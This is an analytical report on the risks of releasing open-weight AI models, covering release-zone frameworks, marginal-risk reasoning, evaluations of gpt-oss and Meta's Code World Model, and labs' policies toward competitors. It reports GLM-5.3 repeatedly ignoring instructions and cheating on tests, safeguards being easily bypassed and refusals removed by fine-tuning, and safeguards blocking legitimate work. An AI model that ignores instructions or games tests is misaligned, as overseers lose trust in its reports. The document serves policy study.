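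OpenAI and Anthropic instead chose standing restrictions that require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. A developer can then help defenders for as long as it likes without giving everyone the same help. But the developer also decides who counts as a defender, and Hugging Face's experience shows that a developer's safeguards can block legitimate work.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

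Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026, about three months after GLM-5.3. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. It contains recommendations for any developer of open-weight models near the frontier, but no promises by Z.ai about its own models, so it only partly substitutes for the safety framework that Z.ai promised in Seoul.

The framework is a companion to one by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and it keeps the laboratory's system of yellow and red lines. Many of the older framework's protections assume that the developer controls access to the model. Tse and colleagues ask what should change when it doesn't, and they consider four dimensions:

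- *Deployment environment*: where and under what rules people use the model. Once the weights are public, this could be anywhere from a hospital to a private computer with no oversight.
- *Threat source*: who or what could cause harm. Open weights reach ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded organisations all at once, and the developer can't exclude any of them.
- *Enabling capability*: what the model makes possible without safeguards. For open weights, the developer should consider what a well-funded group could get out of the model by training it further.
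- *Societal resilience*: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions as a whole rather than testing or scoring each one separately.

Tse and colleagues also argue that open-weight models should have lower thresholds than hosted ones. For example, a developer might require stronger protection for a hosted model once it can complete 20 steps of a simulated attack, but set the limit at 12 steps for an open-weight model, because attackers could improve the model and nobody could monitor them. These numbers are invented, as Tse and colleagues give none. Without numbers, the rule is easy to accept but hard to apply, since a developer could lower its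 threshold by a single step and claim to have followed the advice.

How much lower the threshold should be depends partly on what the developer tests. A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish needs a large margin for capabilities others could add. If it has already tried hard to elicit the model's most dangerous capabilities, including by further training, the margin can be smaller because it mainly has to cover the lack of monitoring and the wider range of users.

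Societal resilience is harder to use. Tse and colleagues write that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. Separate judgements for each society would make sense for a service that a company can offer country by country. But anyone in the world can copy published weights, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

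The framework covers deliberate misuse and accidents but not loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues left this risk out because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse than releasing a proprietary model does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This is a reasonable account of the evidence, but a poor reason to leave the subject out. The framework is about what changes when a developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw its model, and those powers would matter a great deal if a model started acting against its users' wishes. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated on tests. This is far from a loss of control, but if the behaviour became more serious, Z.ai could correct it only in its own service and in future versions.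 Open weights also let independent researchers study how such behaviour arises, which could reduce the risk. The overall effect is uncertain, but a risk management framework should be able to deal with uncertain risks.

### Which zone GLM-5.3 belongs in

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, which determine how a developer should release them:

- *Green*: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has altered to remove the refusals. The developer can publish the weights.
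- *Yellow*: the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by the websites that distribute the model. The developer should restrict the release or carry it out in stages, for example by admitting only vetted researchers, or by offering a hosted version while it decides about the weights.
- *Red*: the model has crossed a red line. The developer should suspend or postpone the release. If it discovers the problem after publishing the weights, it has to rely on others to limit the damage.

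GLM-5.3 is presented as a practical example of staged release but isn't assigned a zone. On 14 August, yellow fits best, because Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to restrict and the framework recommends partner access followed by a hosted service for yellow models. Red is possible but harder to support, because the older framework defines the red lines for hacking and Z.ai doesn't report in the model card whether it tested GLM-5.3 against them.

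The classification on 28 August is more important. Once Z.ai published the weights, GLM-5.3 needed to meet the green standard, under which even an altered copy poses an acceptable risk. Z.ai could argue that publication was the last stage of a staged release, which the framework allows for yellow models, but that stage removed the controls that had made the earlier ones tolerable.

Z.ai could have supported a green rating by testing a version without refusals, as Tse and colleagues recommend, or by showing that GLM-5.3 gave attackers little they didn't already have. The model card reports no such test or evidence. Results since the release suggest a yellow rating. Anthropic got past the safeguards easily, and Irregular found the model better at simulated multi-stage attacks than any other openly available one. Those results don't prove that the risk was unacceptable, because real targets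 often have better defences than simulated ones, and some attackers may already have had similar help from other models.

On the public evidence, GLM-5.3 was a yellow model on both dates, but Z.ai released it as though it had become green. The framework came out too late for Z.ai to have broken it, and the company may have private test results that would justify the decision. The framework doesn't specify what evidence should move a model from yellow to green, so another developer could wait two weeks, publish the weights and reasonably claim to have followed it.

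## Marginal risk: measuring what one more release adds

A developer can defend publishing a dangerous model by showing that attackers already have something just as good. Z.ai gave no such evidence for GLM-5.3, but the defence is a common one among developers of open-weight models. It rests on the idea of *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

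Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A release that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths.

### Choosing the baseline

The second term in the formula depends on the *baseline*, the world a developer compares the release with. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out the same kind of attack.

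| What the attackers can use | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 |
| Only hosted models with safeguards | 1.5 |
| Today's open-weight models as well | 3 |
| The new open-weight model as well | 3.5 |

The release adds 0.5 successful attacks to today's total. The new total is 2 higher than in a world with only hosted models and 2.5 higher than in a world without AI.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the 0.5, the harm its own release adds, because it can't withdraw other companies' models. Someone deciding whether developers in general should publish weights needs the 2, and a government planning its defences needs the full 3.5. It is a mistake to use one figure in place of another, for example by citing the 0.5 as evidence that the world after the release is safe.

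### The 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted their six steps from threat modelling in computer security:

1. *Identify the threat.* Describe the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and what resources they would have.
2. *Assess the existing risk.* Work out how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
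3. *Assess the existing defences.* These might be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Ask what open models add once the first three steps are clear.
5. *Consider new defences.* Society may adapt, sometimes by using the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.*

An analyst measuring the marginal risk of a release can use as the baseline the status quo or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only as a hosted service.

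Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from tailored phishing emails to biological weapons. Six left at least one step incomplete, and four, including those on biological weapons and cybersecurity, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study, for example, found that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people could also find such information on the internet.

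Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study doesn't show that the risk is low. Supporters of open models can blur this distinction. *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, an Open Source Initiative post by one of the paper's co-authors, correctly reports that the evidence was insufficient, but then expresses the hope that debate will focus on "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider hypothetical scenarios, because people may use and modify the model for years.

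Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk high for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

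The second judgement is now out of date. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but in 2026 an open-weight model took over a simulated company network in UK AISI's tests. The six steps are still useful, though a developer would have to repeat them for its own model.

### The US government's 2024 report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the same approach in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a report on open-weight models, and Meta, Microsoft and GitHub were among those who urged the agency to concentrate on marginal risk. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the report, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

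- It is greater for models with open weights than for similar models without them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

In the example above, these conditions would leave only the 0.5. This suited NTIA's purpose, since it was considering restrictions on future releases and couldn't undo past ones. But it also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

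NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later. The evidence was thin, and Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits. NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for better evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might come only after it is published.

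The report is now mainly of historical interest. President Trump rescinded the order behind it in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note.

### The argument for one more release

A second-tier developer that wants to publish a model's weights can argue as follows:

1. Models of comparable ability are already available.
2. People who want to misuse AI can get hold of them.
3. The new model is no easier to misuse than those models.
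4. The new model has real benefits.

Therefore the release adds little harm and some good, and the developer should go ahead. If all four premises are true, this is a strong argument about that one release, but it is difficult to show that they are true.

The first premise has to be about dangerous abilities, because two models can have the same average score while one is much better at the step that stops most attackers. An attacker can also switch between models, so the developer has to compare its model with the best one available for each task. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed this test for hacking, since no other openly available model had done as well in Irregular's simulated attacks.

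The second premise often fails when the comparison is with a frontier lab's hosted model, because attackers can't use that model without its filters and monitoring. An open model that only matches the best hosted model of a few months earlier may therefore give attackers their first access to that level of ability without safeguards. UK AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months at hacking suggests that this happens regularly.

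Attackers can sometimes misuse hosted models too, since safeguards can fail and some attackers can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. A hosted model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it in practice. A developer could estimate this by having testers attempt the same tasks with the hosted model, safeguards included, and with an altered copy of the developer's own model.

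The third premise covers more than refusals. A model can also be easier to misuse because it is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less prone to mistakes. Suppose that in the example, 150 of the 1,000 attackers have the hardware and skill to run today's open models, and that doing so raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, which accounts for the increase from 1.5 to 3 successful attacks. Now a developer publishes a model that is no more capable but is small enough for another 50 attackers to run. If their chances rise by the same amount, the release adds 0.5 successful attacks, even though the first premise is true.

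A model's size still limits some misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But running costs are already falling in some cases. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

A release can also make other companies' models easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Comparing test scores would not capture this harm.

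### Benefits have a baseline too

The fourth premise is true of many open models. Some safety research requires access to the weights, a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that was not designed for them.

But the developer has to measure benefits in the same way as risks. If similar models are already available, the release may add little for most legitimate users as well as for attackers. The developer needs to identify what its model adds for legitimate users, such as better performance in Swahili or a size that fits on a laptop. It should also ask how much of that benefit requires public weights. Tse and colleagues think that controlled downloads for approved users could preserve many of the advantages of openness with less risk.

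Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models' economic effects and relied partly on research about open-source software. One study expected open-source software to contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but that estimate is almost no help in valuing one more model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't offer a way to weigh benefits against risks.

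Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) comes closer to a decision rule. The company, an American developer that had recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". It considers both whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to deal with its misuse are ready. This is better than assuming that openness is good in itself, though developers could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

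### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to measure marginal risk before a release comes from a frontier lab. OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that it asked beforehand about the larger model:

- Could attackers fine-tune it until it reached OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability in biology, chemistry or hacking?
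- Would it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk, so a reassuring answer to one couldn't be mistaken for reassurance about the other.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played that attacker by training versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking.

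OpenAI then compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its own o3 that had no trained refusals. The o3 version was a stand-in for what an attacker might get out of a hosted model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that people rarely write down | About the same as Kimi K2 | One point better |
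| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About the same |

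Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and decided that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models for harm or give them all the same tools, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. A fair comparison would most likely have shown a smaller lead for gpt-oss, which makes their conclusion more convincing.

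The hacking results are less useful for measuring marginal risk, because they compare gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The fine-tuned model would need an estimated 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. These results were good reasons to think the model wasn't very dangerous in 2025, but they don't show how much it added to what other open models could already do.

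The study measured test scores, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of 3 to 5 points into extra successful attacks. A human uplift trial comparing gpt-oss with an older open model would come closer to measuring that effect, though it would still have to use harmless substitute tasks.

A model can also add little marginal risk and still be highly capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that on the test of unwritten know-how, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small advances could eventually reach a dangerous level.

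*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since endorsed the basic approach. It says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to make such estimates rigorous. For its attempt, OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which few second-tier developers could match. Those developers could still do a cheaper version by removing the refusals and giving every model in the comparison the same tools.

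### Meta's Code World Model

The closest second-tier counterpart is Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta tested Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about software, alongside three existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to meaningfully increase the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical or biological weapons beyond the "current ecosystem baseline".

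| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Building exploits (12 tasks) | 1 solved | 1 solved | 2 solved | 2 solved |
| Taking over practice machines (10 machines) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Working with dangerous pathogens | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
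| BioLP-Bench (errors in lab protocols) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

CWM wasn't the best model on any of these tests, which reasonably supports the first premise. The biology results are more informative because gpt-oss-120b was well ahead on all three tests. The hacking results are harder to interpret. When every model fails to take over any machine, the test is too hard to show which is the most dangerous, and one extra success out of twelve could easily be luck. Meta also gave the models only basic tools and fifteen minutes per attempt.

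The main weakness is that Meta didn't test what malicious fine-tuning could do. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That might describe most malicious users, but one expert could alter the model and publish the result for everyone else. Meta acknowledged that fine-tuning was worth testing and said it intended to do so in future. Testing it might not have changed the answer, since attackers could fine-tune the other three models as well, but CWM might have improved more than the others.

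Meta also didn't examine the third premise. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so many more people could run CWM. OpenAI had already published the even smaller gpt-oss-20b, which might have made this difference unimportant, but Meta left that model out of the comparison.

All four models scored above the human experts' 22% on the virology questions. These scores don't establish that the models could help someone build a weapon, because the questions cover only part of the work. But when every model scores this high, one could be no worse than the others and still be unsafe.

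### "Net new" risks

Meta's current safety framework uses a different baseline. It covers only outcomes that are *net new*, which Meta defines as those that people could not currently bring about "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". The outcomes must also be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

This is the no-AI baseline from the example. Other companies' open models don't count as existing tools, so a danger still counts as new even if those models already pose it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use baselines that predate or exclude generative AI. Meta uses the criterion only to determine which outcomes to consider, not to decide whether to release a particular model. It still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones to anticipate its risks and put its test results in context.

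Meta's treatment of Muse Spark shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. On tasks that could be bottlenecks in a biological attack, one existing open-weight model scored higher than Muse Spark. Meta could have argued, as it did for CWM, that Muse Spark added nothing to that danger. But on the equivalent chemical tasks, Muse Spark scored 66.7%, while the best of the three open-weight models scored 53.3%. Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards and offered it only as a hosted service.

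### How little anyone has measured

For the most capable open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, developers have published even less than Meta did for CWM. One more release might add little risk, but these developers haven't given outsiders the evidence to check. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

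Tse and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds it would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals it would need standardised evaluations, and one well below it would need only simplified ones. This would spare small developers a lot of unnecessary work. But the closed frontier is the wrong reference point for marginal risk, because a model can be well behind GPT-6.2 Astra and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. A developer should also compare its model with the best existing open-weight models and test it more thoroughly if it beats them at anything dangerous.

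## Marginal risk when many developers release in turn

Comparing each new model with existing ones can make every release in a series look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing. Suppose ten developers publish open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% over what it was just before. Each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so the increases compound:

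1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

After ten releases, expected harm is about 63% higher than at the start. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which today's open-weight models lead to an expected three successful attacks.

| Releases so far | Expected successful attacks | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | None | None |
| 1 | 3.15 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.83 | 5% | 28% |
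| 10 | 4.89 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 6.24 | 5% | 108% |

Z.ai and Moonshot published GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in less than eleven weeks in the summer of 2026. At that pace, ten releases would take under a year. But the 5% figure is an assumption. A model that is no better than existing ones at anything dangerous may add almost no risk, and defences can improve between releases.

### Krueger's critique

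David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks that developers use marginal risk to make reckless behaviour sound reasonable. He compares them to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make its own conduct more acceptable. Krueger accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk.

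The comparison is a good objection to a crude version of the marginal risk argument, but not to a careful one. Two such laboratories would have a 1.99% chance of starting at least one pandemic each month, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost its full risk. Someone who analysed marginal risk correctly would therefore reject the second laboratory too. Open-weight models can be different because an attacker may need only one of them. If two models are equally useful to attackers, the second may add very little risk.

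Krueger's second objection is that developers can get around a limit on marginal risk by making smaller releases. Suppose a company refuses to publish any model that raises expected harm by more than 10%. A model that raises it by 20% would fail, but the company could reach almost the same level with two releases that raise it by 9.5% each. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, since frequent small updates are normal in software development. Having many developers makes the problem worse. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, expected harm rises by about 10%.

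Krueger also argues that the rule discourages cooperation. He thinks developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, but a company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed has less reason to seek such an agreement. One reader objected that AI companies don't justify their work this way and instead believe that their involvement improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticising the growing acceptance of marginal risk as a policy standard, whatever individuals' motives are.

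### What a third developer adds

Krueger had also argued that because there are only about three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. An unacceptable risk of human extinction would probably still be unacceptable if divided by ten.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent later disasters, but it has a 90% chance of being misaligned. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

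0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total, because someone else would probably have built the system anyway.

But any of the three could call itself the third and truthfully say that if it alone stopped, the risk would fall by 2.88 points. These reductions add up to 8.64 points, yet if all three stopped, the risk would fall by the full 89.28. Marginal risk is therefore the right figure for predicting what happens if one developer stops, but a poor way to divide responsibility for what they do together. An equal division would assign each developer 29.76 points. Developers of similar open-weight models are in much the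 same position. Withdrawing any one of the models might change almost nothing, even though a lot of harm could have been prevented if none had ever been published.

Krueger agreed that his calculation had been too simple and corrected it. He gave two reasons why it overstated marginal risk:

- *The harm can have more than one sufficient cause.* If two AI systems would each have killed everyone, removing one makes no difference. This matters less when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total.
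- *The risks are linked.* Developers use similar technology, so if one company's system turns out to be unsafe, the others' probably will too.

He also pointed to an opposing effect, that more developers mean more competition and perhaps more risk-taking. The commenter's example leaves this out because it holds the chance of misalignment at 90% regardless of how many companies are racing. If a third competitor made everyone hurry and raised that chance to 95%, the total would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

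The example also assumes a single, final catastrophe. Misuse of today's open-weight models is more likely to cause many separate harms, and one criminal's successful attack doesn't prevent later ones.

### What the labs' policies say about competitors

Frontier labs have their own version of the marginal risk argument. They commit to certain safeguards but leave room to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause. It applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and may not have comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

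- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Under the same document, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't explicitly apply to this decision, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release without any public announcement.

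The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 version.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. As GovAI describes it, the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The policy now has two kinds of provision about competitors:

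- *Promises that depend on the competition.* If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.
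- *Extra scrutiny for marginal risk arguments.* If Anthropic decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively low, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

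Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic at least explained its reasons at length, whereas xAI did not explain its changes. The explanation makes Anthropic's decision easier to judge, but it doesn't restore the old pledge's limit, which applied whatever competitors did.

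Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it sets no conditions like the three in OpenAI's framework.

Meta has no equivalent clause, but one of its tests for critical risk, whether deploying a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, could have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed an earlier version with the same phrase, point out that it defines risk relative to existing capabilities. If another company had already published a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model didn't do so uniquely. Meta uses a no-AI baseline to choose which outcomes to consider, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

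### How a weak release could loosen a leader's rules

Suppose a second-tier developer publishes the weights of a model that can significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's clause, the effects could spread like this:

1. Someone removes the model's refusals and shares the altered copy.
2. OpenAI downloads the model, tests it and confirms that it has reached High capability without comparable safeguards.
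3. OpenAI's own filters now prevent fewer attacks, because some of the people they block can use the open model instead. OpenAI decides that it can let ordinary users ask about certain laboratory methods without meaningfully increasing the overall risk.
4. OpenAI announces the change and shows that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's.
5. The next developer compares its model with both the open model and OpenAI's less restricted service, and finds that it adds little.

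OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival adds almost no protection here, because an altered open-weight model has no working safeguards and nearly any filter would be an improvement. The main protection is the first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI would judge whether its own product meets that condition.

OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High biological threshold, so a model still counts as High no matter how many similar models other companies release. But the safeguards that a High model needs can change.

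The open model would also justify only a limited relaxation. Because open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, a leading lab's newest model can often do dangerous things that no open model can. OpenAI could reasonably stop blocking help that people can already get elsewhere and keep blocking the rest. A company that relaxed its rules for a whole field because a weaker model was available would give attackers help that the weaker model could not.

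OpenAI's recent conduct, by contrast, has been more cautious. Axios reported that the company had paused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and strengthened its monitoring. Those measures followed concerns about its own models, however, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a careless competitor.

### When restraint may not help

Anthropic has a serious argument for abandoning its unilateral pledge. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the commenter's example, a developer that withdrew would reduce the risk by 2.88 points but lose all its influence over the outcome. If it was much more careful than the other two developers, its withdrawal could increase the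 risk.

But every company can believe that it is the careful one. Anthropic also gave up the pledge because it feared a situation that, by its own account, had "not yet arisen". And a pause can persuade competitors or governments that the danger is real, which the example leaves out. A company that says in advance that it won't pause alone gives up some of that influence.

There is a separate case for tolerating open-weight releases, even dangerous ones. An AI safety researcher made it in 2025 about models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The comparison was with a world where only well-protected closed models had this ability. He still thought the benefits were probably larger, for two reasons:

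- Researchers outside the AI companies could retrain the models and study their internal workings, which would help them learn how to keep more powerful systems under control.
- More people would see what AI can do and take its dangers seriously.

The argument depends on how likely a much larger disaster is. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open-weight models would have to reduce expected deaths by about 0.006% to offset 100,000 deaths in a year. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, since open models might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone who thought a takeover very unlikely would give more weight to the 100,000 deaths.

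The defence is also narrower than a developer might want. The researcher declined to campaign for such releases and called publishing the weights a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take. He thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also said that failing to test models properly for biological risks would be unacceptable. On the public evidence up to June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral don't meet that standard.

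Frontier labs could get some of the same benefits by giving outside safety researchers deeper access to closed models, which would weaken the case for publishing the weights.

### Three possible remedies

| Remedy | What happens with ten releases of 5% each | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The tenth developer reports a 63% rise | One developer can start alone |
| Cumulative limit, such as 20% a year | The first three releases fit, and the fourth would exceed the limit | Every developer that might release a model |
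| Shared thresholds | Releases continue until a model reaches the threshold, then every developer needs stronger safeguards | Every developer that might reach the threshold |

A *fixed baseline* compares every model with the same starting point. OpenAI's 2021 comparison is one example. Anthropic also uses one to assess whether a model could replace rare weapons experts, comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows gradual increases, but it doesn't settle what the tenth developer should do, because most of the 63% came from other developers and withdrawing one model wouldn't undo it. The comparison also gets harder to make over time, as fewer people work without newer AI.

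A *cumulative limit* would cap the total increase in risk over a period. Krueger mentions a version of this, an allowed rate of increase, but says he hasn't seen anyone propose it. The cap would keep small increases from adding up without limit, but someone would have to divide the allowance among developers. If the first to release could use all of it, companies would have a reason to hurry. A cumulative limit would also require measurements that don't exist, since no one can reliably tell a 5% increase in expected harm from a 10% one.

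*Shared thresholds* are more practical because developers already test for particular dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers common, standardised thresholds urgently needed. For open-weight models, useful thresholds would have to include one beyond which developers stop publishing the weights, because most other safeguards would stop working after release.

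OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. One measure of progress would be *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI left open both the first threshold and what would count as passing. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

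His criticism is fair for now, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing numbers. These thresholds concern the most capable systems, which is a harder problem because a dangerous open-weight model from a second-tier developer could stay below all of them.

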